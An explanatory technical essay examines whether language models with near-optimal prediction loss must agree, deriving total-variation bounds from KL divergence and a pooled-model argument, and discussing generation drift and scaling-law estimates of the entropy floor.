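# Does near-optimal prediction loss force language models to agree?

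## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train the model by running a neural network over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. These adjustments reduce the cross-entropy loss, which has a minimum above zero that no predictor can beat, because text is partly unpredictable.

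If two language models both come very close to the lowest possible prediction loss, then both must give nearly the true probabilities, and so nearly the same probabilities as each other. Their outputs would not depend on who trained them, their architecture or their random starting point. This argument is sound in its ideal form, but it needs more premises than those given here.

### Loss, entropy and KL divergence

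*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) informally describes a language model as a collection of probability distributions over the next symbol, or token, one for each string that might precede it (the context). Let D(x | c) be the true probability that token x follows context c, and p(x | c) the probability that a model gives it. If x is the next token, the model's log loss is −log p(x | c), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if the model gave the token probability 1, 0.69 nats if it gave 1/2, 4.6 nats if it gave 1/100, and infinite if it gave 0.

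The cross-entropy loss is the average of this cost over text from D:

loss(p) = average over contexts c of [ −Σ D(x | c) log p(x | c) ]

where the sum runs over all tokens x. A perfect predictor would use D's own probabilities. Its loss is the entropy of the text:

H = average over contexts c of [ −Σ D(x | c) log D(x | c) ]

To see how far above H another model must lie, split the cost of each token in two:

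−log p = −log D + log(D/p)

Averaged over tokens and contexts, the left side becomes the model's loss and the first term on the right becomes the entropy. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from D to the model:

KL(D‖p) = Σ D(x | c) log[ D(x | c) / p(x | c) ]

loss(p) = H + average over contexts c of KL(D‖p)

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) obtain this decomposition by the same substitution in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The entropy term depends only on the data, and the model affects the loss only through the KL term, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. These properties of the KL term follow from the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1. Setting z = p/D, multiplying by D and summing gives Σ D log(p/D) ≤ Σ(p − D). The left side is minus the KL divergence,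 and the right side is at most zero because the p's add up to at most 1 and the D's to exactly 1.

A model's excess loss, ε, is its loss minus the entropy. By the decomposition, ε equals the average KL divergence from D to the model. Cotterell and colleagues motivate ε using coding theory, where it is the average extra length per token that results from compressing text that follows D with a code designed for p.

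KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and a model gives one of them probability 1. Then KL(D‖p) is infinite, because the model gives probability 0 to a token that occurs half the time, while KL(p‖D) is only 0.69 nats. Training uses KL(D‖p), which penalizes a model heavily for ruling out something that occurs but only slightly for spreading a bit of probability over gibberish.

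To illustrate all of these quantities in one context, suppose that only three tokens can follow "The cat slept on the", with the probabilities below, and that two models each get these probabilities slightly wrong.

| Next token | True probability | Model A | Model B | Log loss of A | Log loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| mat | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.386 | 1.050 |
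| roof | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.897 | 1.386 |
| Average, weighted by true probability | | | | 1.051 | 1.050 |

The entropy here is 1.030 nats, so each model has an excess loss of about 0.021 nats. A's probability for "sofa", the most likely token, is 10 percentage points too high, and B's is 10 points too low. They therefore differ by 20 points on that token, even though their losses are almost the same and both are close to the minimum.

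### The argument in steps

1. Text comes from a distribution D, which fixes a true probability for every next token in every context.
2. A model's loss on text from D equals the entropy of D plus the average KL divergence from D to the model.
3. The entropy is the same for every model, so a model whose loss lies ε above it has an average KL divergence of exactly ε.
4. When ε is small, the model's probabilities are close to D's in most contexts, counting each context as often as it occurs.
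5. Two models that are both close to D are close to each other.

Steps 2 and 3 are algebra. Step 5 needs a little more care because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In the example above, the divergences from A to the truth and from the truth to B are each 0.021, but the divergence from A to B is 0.083, about twice their sum. The step still holds if one converts to a measure that obeys the rule, but the resulting bound is somewhat looser.

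### Who has put it forward

The decomposition in step 2 is textbook information theory. It entered the discussion of large models through scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how loss falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves with a constant part and a part that shrinks with scale. They interpreted the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy and the shrinking part as an estimate of the remaining KL divergence. This interpretation required them to assume that an infinitely large transformer (the standard architecture of language models) could reproduce the data distribution exactly. They judged that billion-parameter models might already be nearly perfect for images of 8 by 8 pixels, but they could not yet extract a meaningful estimate of the entropy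 of natural language.

James Betker drew the bolder conclusion, that models trained on the same data become alike, in a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he reported that nearly every model with enough weights and enough training time on a given dataset "converges to the same point". He concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, rather than the architecture, hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) or choice of optimizer, and that a name like ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

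This is a practitioner's observation, and the post contains no measurements or derivation. His examples come from image generation, where he said large networks of quite different design produced the same images. That similarity is weaker than the agreement the argument is meant to establish, because two models can produce similar typical outputs and still give very different probabilities to less typical ones. His condition, enough weights and training time, also differs from the argument's, because it may not bring a model's loss near the entropy.

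Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) state in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that language models would all converge to the same model if they could fit the data-generating distribution perfectly. This follows from the fact that KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions. The paper adds that convergence in practice may be uneven across contexts, or may fail in some of them. In its experiments, models that differed only in random seed grew less alike for part of training while each was getting closer to the data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond outputs and proposes that the internal representations of networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

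The argument also has a version for models that predict numbers. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) point out that if two models each have a mean squared error of at most ε, the average squared difference between their predictions is also of order ε, because both can be compared with a hypothetical perfect predictor. They mention this mainly to set it aside, writing that such bounds "will rarely apply" because few settings allow near-perfect prediction. Models from the same distribution, they add, might frequently disagree, a phenomenon known as predictive multiplicity or the Rashomon effect.

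Their objection only partly applies to text. In their example, a perfect model matches every actual outcome. No language model could do that, because even someone who knew D would often be wrong about the next word, as in the example of the cat. The log-loss argument instead compares each model with the true probabilities, so it can apply even to highly unpredictable text, provided the excess loss is small. Real models may not get that close to the true probabilities, and this part of the objection still applies.

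### What the argument takes for granted

Step 1 assumes that there is a true distribution to be close to. Cotterell and colleagues state the usual assumption, that the strings in a corpus are independent draws from one unknown distribution. They note that cutting documents into chunks, a common practice, already breaks this assumption, though with little practical harm. A deeper problem is saying what the distribution is. People wrote the pages on the web, and there is no record of how probable each next word was. The argument is more interesting if D is the source that would also supply new pages of the same kind, but that source is an idealisation. If D were instead defined as picking a page at random from a fixed collection, a few dozen tokens would usually identify the page and make the rest of it certain, so only a model that had memorised the collection would come near the entropy.

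For the same reason, the relevant loss is the loss on fresh text. Most long contexts in a finite training corpus occur exactly once, each with a single continuation. A large enough model can store many of those continuations and push its training loss below the entropy of the source, so a low training loss is weak evidence about the probabilities the model assigns on other text.

The argument also requires that both models be compared on the same D. Perfect models of two different corpora will differ wherever the corpora do, without contradicting the argument. The context must be the same too. Cagnetta and colleagues note that the entropy of the next token never rises as the context grows, so a model that uses a hundred tokens of context generally has a higher floor than one that uses ten thousand, and both can reach their floors while giving different probabilities. A more practical problem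 is that the models may use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If their vocabularies differ, one cannot compute a KL divergence between their next-token distributions, as Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge. Converting both to probabilities over bytes or words might solve this. Developers also usually train a model further towards other goals, such as human approval of its answers, before releasing it. The argument covers the model before this further training.

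Having losses near the entropy is a much stronger condition than having equal losses, because two models with equal losses can still disagree almost completely. Suppose that after the context "The coin came up", "heads" and "tails" each have a true probability of 1/2. One model gives "heads" 0.99 and "tails" 0.01, and another gives the reverse. Each model's loss is almost zero half of the time and 4.6 nats the other half, so both average 2.31 nats. If each model raises its larger probability to 0.999, they disagree even more, but their losses are still equal, now at 3.45 nats. The entropy is only 0.69 nats, so each of the original models has an excess loss of 1.61 nats, which shows that neither is near-optimal. Equal losses can hide disagreement in less contrived cases too. For example, a model that is strong on source code and weak on poetry can have the same average loss as one with the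 opposite profile.

A given kind of model may not be able to reach the entropy. The standard theory assumes that the architecture can represent the true distribution, which Cotterell and colleagues concede is arguably false in practice. If the assumption fails, training aims for the representable distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the truth, which still has an excess loss that no amount of data will remove.

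In the conclusion, agreement means only that the models' output probabilities are close on average, with each context weighted by how often D produces it. Models that agree in this sense can still write different words. If two copies of a perfect predictor independently pick a random next token for the sleeping cat, using the true probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, they will pick the same one only 38% of the time. Always taking the most likely token does not reliably make the choices match. If one model gives the two leading candidates probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.40 and 0.41, the models will choose different tokens every time in that context, even though their probabilities are almost the same.

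## How far apart can two near-optimal models be?

In the sleeping cat example, the KL divergence from model A to model B was about four times each model's excess loss, but in general the KL divergence between two near-optimal models can be arbitrarily large. Any guarantee that they agree therefore has to use a different measure, usually total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Small excess losses keep the TV between two models small for a single next token, but they guarantee much less for long texts.

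### Why KL divergence has no limit here

Suppose that in some context the next token is always *a*, so that D gives it probability 1. Model p gives *a* a probability of 0.99 and another token, *b*, a probability of 0.01. Model q gives *b* only e^−30, about one in ten trillion, and *a* everything else. The excess loss of p is −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, and that of q is practically zero. Both are excellent predictors in this context, and yet

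KL(p‖q) ≈ 0.99 log 0.99 + 0.01 log(0.01 / e^−30) ≈ −0.01 + 0.25 = 0.24

If q gave *b* a probability of e^−300 instead, the divergence would be 2.9 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks further, while the excess losses hardly change.

The trouble comes from the weights. Knowing both losses fixes one average of the log ratio log(p/q), namely the average that uses D's probabilities as weights:

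Σ D log(p/q) = KL(D‖q) − KL(D‖p)

KL(p‖q) averages the same log ratio using p's probabilities. These are close to D's, but the log ratio can be enormous on tokens that D rarely produces, so a small difference in probability there can change the average a lot. In the example, the log ratio at *b* is about 25. D gives *b* probability 0 and p gives it 0.01, which accounts for the whole 0.25. Sason (2014) notes in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* that the KL divergence in one direction can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence in the other direction is fixed.

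Despite this large divergence, the two models' outputs differ little. In this context p produces *b* about once in a hundred tries and q almost never, so the TV between them is only 0.01.

### The usual repair

Two standard facts give a bound in TV. The first is Pinsker's inequality, which limits TV by the square root of a KL divergence:

TV(D, p) ≤ √( KL(D‖p) / 2 )

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, present it as one member of a family of such inequalities. (Their total variation is twice the one used here, so their constant looks different.)

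The second fact is that TV obeys the triangle inequality. For every token, the gap between p and q is at most the gap between p and D plus the gap between D and q, and TV is half the sum of these gaps over all tokens. Going from p to q by way of D therefore gives

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(D‖p) / 2 ) + √( KL(D‖q) / 2 )

If both models have an excess loss of ε, the right side is √(2ε). Because of the square root, cutting the excess loss to a quarter only halves the bound on their disagreement. When ε is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1, so any two distributions satisfy it.

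### A sharper bound from pooling the models

A better bound for models with equal excess losses comes from asking how much one could gain by combining them. The pooled model g averages the log-probabilities of p and q and then rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

g(x) = √( p(x) q(x) ) / BC(p, q), where BC(p, q) = Σ √( p(x) q(x) )

The rescaling factor BC is the overlap, or Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no outcomes. Taking logs gives −log g = −½ log p − ½ log q + log BC. Averaging this over D and subtracting the entropy from both sides turns each log loss into an excess loss:

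KL(D‖g) = ½ KL(D‖p) + ½ KL(D‖q) + log BC(p, q)

or, rearranged,

−log BC(p, q) = ½ [ KL(D‖p) + KL(D‖q) ] − KL(D‖g)

In words, the pooled model's loss is lower than the average loss of p and q by exactly −log BC. The more the two models disagree, the more pooling them helps. But no model can have a loss below the entropy, so the gain from pooling cannot exceed the average excess loss of the two models. Two models that are both close to the entropy therefore have little room to disagree. In symbols, KL(D‖g) is never negative, so if ε now stands for the average of the two excess losses,

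−log BC(p, q) ≤ ε, and hence BC(p, q) ≥ e^(−ε)

The identity is much older than language models. Van Erven and Harremoës give a version with unequal weights on p and q and credit the information theorist Imre Csiszár with an earlier use. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometric mean to combine larger sets of models, because it has the lowest average KL divergence to the models in the set.

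The cat example shows that the bound can be nearly tight. The overlap of models A and B is 0.9794, so −log BC is 0.02087, while their average excess loss is 0.02089. The difference of 0.00002 nats is the excess loss of the pooled model, whose probabilities of 0.500, 0.302 and 0.198 almost exactly match the true ones. A's and B's errors are nearly opposite, so pooling nearly cancels them.

It remains to convert overlap into TV. Sason proves the relation by writing |p − q| as |√p − √q| times (√p + √q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum:

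TV(p, q) ≤ ½ √( Σ(√p − √q)² ) √( Σ(√p + √q)² )

The first sum equals 2 − 2BC and the second equals 2 + 2BC, so the right side simplifies to √(1 − BC²). Since BC is at least e^(−ε),

TV(p, q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−2ε) )

For the cat this gives a limit of 0.202, and the actual TV between the two models is 0.200.

The bound so far applies to a single context. Excess loss varies between contexts, and a model's overall loss reflects only the average. Because √(1 − e^(−2ε)) is a concave function of ε, its average over contexts is at most its value at the average ε. The average TV over all contexts is therefore at most √(1 − e^(−2ε)), where ε is now averaged over contexts as well as over the two models.

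Suppose the excess loss is 0 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. The average TV is then at most 0.21, compared with 0.31 if the excess loss were 0.05 in every context. Uneven errors lower the limit on average disagreement but concentrate the disagreement, which could reach 0.43 in the worse half of the contexts.

| Excess loss ε (nats per token) | Limit on TV by Pinsker and the triangle inequality | Limit on TV by the pooled model |
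|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.93 |

To interpret these numbers, suppose a judge sees one token, equally likely to have come from either model, and has to guess which model produced it. A judge using the best possible strategy is right with probability ½ + ½TV. That is at most 57% at ε = 0.01 and at most 81% at ε = 0.25, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Which row of the table applies to real models is an empirical question that is hard to answer because nobody knows the entropy of text.

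For small ε the two limits are nearly the same, so the pooled model's main advantages are that its limit is exact and that it still gives one when the losses are well above the entropy. When the two excess losses are unequal, the older method, which uses Pinsker's inequality, can give a tighter limit. If p has an excess loss of 0.02 and q is perfect, their average is 0.01 and the pooled-model limit is 0.14, but Pinsker's inequality applied to p alone gives 0.10.

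### When the bound is exact

Let D be a fair coin, so that two tokens each have a true probability of ½. Model p gives them ½ + δ and ½ − δ, and model q gives the mirror image, ½ − δ and ½ + δ. Each model has an excess loss of

ε = −½ log[ 4 (½ + δ)(½ − δ) ] = −½ log(1 − 4δ²)

Then 1 − e^(−2ε) = 4δ², so the limit on TV is 2δ. The actual TV is also 2δ, because the two models' probabilities for each token differ by 2δ. Both inequalities in the derivation are equalities here, one because the pooled model is a fair coin with no excess loss, and the other because the mirror-image pair is the one Sason identifies as having the largest possible overlap for its TV. No bound that depends only on the average excess loss can therefore be tighter.

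In this example, the two models' most likely tokens differ whenever δ is above 0. At ε = 0.001, model p gives the first token a probability of 0.522 and model q gives it 0.478. So unless ε is exactly zero, the bound does not guarantee that two models produce the same output under greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most likely token.

The worst case requires the possible tokens to split into two groups of about equal total probability, with p overrating one group and q underrating it. The cat example came so close to the limit because "sofa" has a true probability of 0.50, and "mat" and "roof" together have the other 0.50.

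When the next token is certain, the same excess loss permits much less disagreement. If D gives *a* probability 1, a model with excess loss ε gives *a* probability e^(−ε). Two such models differ most when they put their remaining probability on different tokens, which makes the TV between them 1 − e^(−ε), or roughly ε for small ε. At ε = 0.01, that is about 0.01 instead of 0.14. Changing the greedy output also takes more excess loss here, because another token can overtake *a* only if the model's excess loss in that context is at least log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

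Most contexts lie between a fair coin and a certainty. Suppose the most likely token under the true distribution leads every other token by a margin m. A model that ranks some other token first must have a TV of at least m/2 from the true distribution, so by Pinsker's inequality its excess loss in that context is at least m²/2. With a lead of 50 percentage points, this comes to 0.125 nats, and any two models that both stay below that figure in the context must choose the same token. With a lead of 2 points, the threshold is only 0.0002 nats. Near-optimal models can therefore choose different tokens mainly where the true probabilities are nearly tied, and there either choice is about as good a prediction as the other.

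### From single tokens to whole texts

A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Taking logs turns this product into a sum, so the log loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The entropy of D over texts is likewise a sum over tokens. Subtracting this entropy from the model's average loss gives the chain rule for KL divergence: over texts of n tokens, the divergence from D to the model is the sum of the average divergences at the n positions. If the excess loss per token is ε, the excess loss per text is nε.

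Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) use this decomposition in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* to measure how far apart two models are. Because an exact calculation would have to go through every possible text, they sample texts from the first model, compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, and add up the results. Each term in the decomposition is an average over contexts that the first distribution produces. For excess loss, the first distribution is D, so the contexts are pieces of real text.

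The derivation of the TV bound works for any list of outcomes, so it applies to whole texts with nε in place of ε:

TV between texts ≤ √( 1 − e^(−2nε) )

At ε = 0.05, the limit is already 0.93 after 20 tokens, so it rules out very little. Two models can be that far apart if the first token determines the rest of the text and both models make all their errors on that token.

Small errors spread evenly over the text have almost the same effect. Take the fair coin again, with ε = 0.05 for each model, so that p gives heads a probability of 0.654 and q gives it 0.346, and let each model write 20 tosses. The overlaps multiply because the tosses are independent, a case of the additivity that van Erven and Harremoës prove. The overlap is e^(−0.05) per toss and e^(−1), or 0.37, over 20 tosses. Another of Sason's inequalities, that TV is at least 1 − BC, then gives a TV of at least 0.63, and the exact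 value is 0.84.

Over 1,000 tosses, the overlap between the two distributions of texts is e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22. A typical text from p has about 654 heads and a typical text from q about 346, each with a standard deviation of 15. You can therefore tell which model produced a text by counting the heads, although a guess based on a single toss would be right only 65% of the time.

This bound guarantees a TV below 0.1 between 1,000-token texts only if the excess loss is at most 0.000005 nats per token. But TV is a strict standard for long texts, because it counts any detectable difference as disagreement. Two models that differ only in how often they write "however" or leave out a comma would have almost no overlap over a long enough text, though few readers would mind. The text-level bound cannot separate these differences from differences in content. It does show that near-optimal loss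 per token does not by itself make two models' long outputs statistically alike.

### Drift in generated text

In the coin example, an error on one toss has no effect on the next. But when a language model generates text, its earlier output becomes part of the context, so one odd word can lead to a context that rarely or never occurs in real text. Because excess loss is an average over real contexts, it gives almost no information about what the model does in such a context.

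*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) looks for this problem by comparing a model's loss on real text with its entropy rate, the average uncertainty of its next-token predictions when it continues its own output. The two are equal for a perfect model. In the models tested, the entropy rate was higher than the loss and kept rising as the generated text grew longer.

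The figures are perplexities. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. For GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own long generations, a gap of about 0.95 nats per token. Perplexity rose from 28.1 to 34.7 for a smaller transformer trained on a news corpus, and from 29.8 to 49.4 and from 58.3 to 93.1 for two models of an older recurrent design.

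Braverman and colleagues also proved how large the gap can be. For texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of M tokens and an excess loss of at most ε per token, they showed that

| loss − entropy rate | ≤ √( 2ε(T + 1) ) × ( log M + log(1/ε) / T )

In the proof, the chain rule bounds the KL divergence over the whole text by Tε. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the average of any bounded quantity differs between real and generated text by at most its largest value times √(2Tε). The proof applies this to the log loss of the text divided by its length. To keep this loss bounded, the proof first mixes a small share of uniformly random text into the model, so that no text has a vanishingly small probability. This mixing adds the extra terms in the formula.

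The entropy rate is at most log M, which a model reaches by choosing words uniformly at random. When ε is around 1/T, the right side of the inequality already exceeds log M, so the bound no longer rules anything out. For texts of 1,000 tokens, this happens at an excess loss of 0.001 nats, where two models' next-token probabilities differ by at most 0.04 in TV on average.

The large gap that the proof allows can actually occur. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that follows the true distribution perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words, where T is the length of the text. With T = 1,000, the model gives each token of real text about 0.999 times its true probability, so its excess loss is about 0.001 nats per token. Yet 63% of the texts it writes have turned into gibberish by the last token, and about 37% of its tokens are random.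 A second model could have the same small chance of getting stuck repeating a single word. It would have the same low excess loss as the first model, but most of its texts would end in repetition instead of gibberish.

They also proposed a correction that raises the model's probability for each whole text to the power 1 + α, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and uses the α that gives the lowest loss on real text. The slope of the loss with respect to α is proportional to the gap between the average log-probability of real texts and that of generated texts. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the gap is also zero and the entropy rate equals the loss. The correction cannot increase the loss, because α = 0 gives the original model.

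The rescaling, however, requires a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute. The practical version looks one step ahead and lowers the probability of words after which the model would be unusually uncertain, again with a single fitted parameter. On a recurrent model, this reduced the perplexity of long generations by almost 20 points.

The drift persists in larger models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on four families of open models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 short stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy kept rising as the models generated more text, while their loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on.

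For the two kinds of prose, the gap scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger had a gap only about 11% smaller. For code the power was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halved the gap. Larger models predict human text better, so their excess loss, which the agreement argument relies on, must be lower. Yet in long prose outputs they drift almost as much as small models.

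Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. In their simplified account, a model that writes a token it saw only once in training goes off course from then on. If the frequency of the token ranked i in the data falls as 1/i^α, the chance of writing such a token shrinks as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is nearly zero and the chance barely shrinks, because more data keeps bringing in new rare words. For code, they measured an α of 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. Both predictions are near the measured values, but the explanation is tentative because there are only three datasets and the training data of most of these models is not public.

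Chatbots still write long, coherent answers, partly because people rarely use the raw probabilities. They often lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards the more likely tokens at every step. Cao and colleagues found that this reduced the entropy of generated text but increased the loss on human text. Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, had the same two effects, and in the largest models it left the entropy too low. Both methods make each model's output steadier, but they also move the model further from D, which weakens the guarantee that two models agree.

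In theory, this trade-off is avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that one can match entropy to loss without raising the loss, if one can accurately predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each candidate token. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and they call it impractical.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents a version that is feasible to run. The method, EPIC, estimates the uncertainty over the next several tokens and uses it to adjust each candidate's probability. Upper and lower limits on that uncertainty let it skip all but a handful of candidates. Ahmed and Singh report better results than three standard sampling methods on grade-school mathematics problems, creative writing and summaries, though another language model did much of the judging for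 the writing and summaries.

These corrections adjust one number, the average uncertainty, to make generated text resemble human text. Two models can have the same average uncertainty and still assign quite different probabilities to the same text. The drift measurements are also limited as evidence about agreement, because each compares a model with human text rather than with another model, and the models that drift could in principle all drift in the same direction.

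## How near are language models to the entropy of text?

The limit on disagreement derived from the pooled model is strict at an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, but it barely constrains disagreement at 1 nat. A model's excess loss is its loss minus the entropy of the text. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can measure its loss on fresh text, but they can't measure the entropy directly and usually estimate it by extrapolating from the losses of many models.

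### Estimating the floor from training runs

Developers train a series of models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fit a formula with five constants to the final losses:

L(N, m) = E + A/N^α + B/m^β

N is the number of parameters and m is the number of training tokens (most papers write D for m). The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and m grow, leaving E, the irreducible loss.

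The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered the data from a published figure, reading each model's loss off the colour of its point to an accuracy of about 0.01, and fitted the formula to 240 of these points. Their constants came out different:

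Hoffmann and colleagues: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/m^0.2849

Besiroglu and colleagues: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/m^0.3658

The main cause was that the original fitting procedure stopped before it had found the best constants, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The newer formula fits the recovered data better, and its E has a standard error of 0.03.

The table applies both formulas to Chinchilla and to the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The last column gives the upper limit on the average TV between two models that each have the excess loss shown.

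| Formula | Model | Predicted loss | Size term | Data term | Excess over E | Limit on TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.921 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 0.60 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Llama 3 405B | 1.812 | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.119 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.974 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 0.52 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Llama 3 405B | 1.893 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.37 |

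Even the lowest of these limits, a TV of 0.37, is weak, because it would allow a judge who sees one token to tell which of two models produced it 69% of the time. The calculation is also sensitive to small changes in the constants. The body of the 2022 paper rounds the exponent 0.2849 to 0.28, and with the rounded constants Chinchilla's excess rises from 0.227 to 0.247.

More scale would tighten the limit only slowly. An excess loss of 0.01 would bring it down to 0.14. If the size and data terms each contributed half of that excess, then by the newer formula, reaching it would take about 210 trillion parameters and 2.3 quadrillion tokens, or about 530 times Llama 3's parameters and 150 times its training text. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so the run would need nearly 80,000 times as much as Llama 3's.

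### Why E is not the entropy

E is the loss that the formula predicts one particular recipe will approach as developers scale it up, though papers often treat it as a property of language or of the data. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes it as the entropy of natural text, and *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), which refits the formula to a newer web corpus called DCLM, describes it as a loss inherent to the dataset. If the architecture cannot represent the true distribution, or the models see too little context, some excess loss remains at any scale, and the fit counts it as part of E. No series of models can approach a loss below the entropy, so even a perfectly extrapolated E would be at or above it. If E is above the entropy, a model's loss minus E underestimates its excess loss,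 and the true limits on TV are weaker than those in the table.

E also depends on the tokeniser and on whether padding is counted. A tokeniser whose tokens cover 10% more text raises the entropy per token by about 10%, which at E = 1.8 is 0.18 nats, more than the newer formula's whole excess for Chinchilla. The Chinchilla formulas are therefore only a rough guide to Llama 3, which has its own tokeniser and corpus. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) averages its reported losses over every position in a 256-token window, including the padding after short articles. Models learn to predict padding almost perfectly, so if a share p of the positions is padding, the reported loss and the fitted E are both multiplied by about 1 − p. With 6% padding, an E of 1.8 would fall by 0.11 nats. For this reason, the paper warns against comparing its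 absolute losses across corpora.

Extrapolation adds error. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well inside the range of the original experiments, the two Chinchilla formulas both predict a loss of 2.53 nats and differ by less than 0.001. But their values of E differ by 0.124 nats. For Llama 3, the older formula predicts a loss of 1.812 nats, which is slightly below the newer formula's floor, E.

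Over the range of the data, a loss curve that falls slowly toward a lower floor can look almost the same as one that falls quickly toward a higher floor. In an extreme case from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor, E, out of a fit to six models of the open Pythia family changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The paper adds that studying the loss above the floor requires an extremely accurate estimate of E, which is often unavailable until one has fitted the whole curve.

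Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined how tightly the data constrain the fitted constants. They ran the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and Meta's data for Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the extrapolations at 300 times the largest training run. Depending on the dataset, the extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread came from imperfect optimisation, since the standard fits missed the best achievable fit by between 2% and 180%. But better optimisation does not remove the problem, since two fits within 1% of the optimum in a synthetic example still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

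An error of 0.1 nats in E is as large as the excess loss that the agreement argument relies on. If the newer E is 0.1 too high, Llama 3's excess loss is 0.175 and the limit on TV rises from 0.37 to 0.54. If E is 0.1 too low, Llama 3's predicted loss is below the entropy, which is impossible.

### Losses measured on recent text

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) avoids some of these problems by scoring 77 public checkpoints on the same web text, collected in August 2026, and by measuring loss per byte, which reduces the effect of the tokeniser. It uses a working floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. With the floor at 0.317, the loss above it falls as model size to the power of −0.19 to −0.31, depending on the model family, so a tenfold increase in parameters removes between about a third and a half of the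 excess.

The paper also tests a small correction to each model's predictions and reports the improvement in bits and as a percentage of the model's loss. These figures imply a loss of about 0.70 bits per byte for Pythia-12B and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 2024 model. The floor is 0.46 bits per byte. At just under five bytes per token, the two models' losses exceed the floor by about 0.8 and 0.5 nats per token, which limits TV to 0.89 and 0.79.

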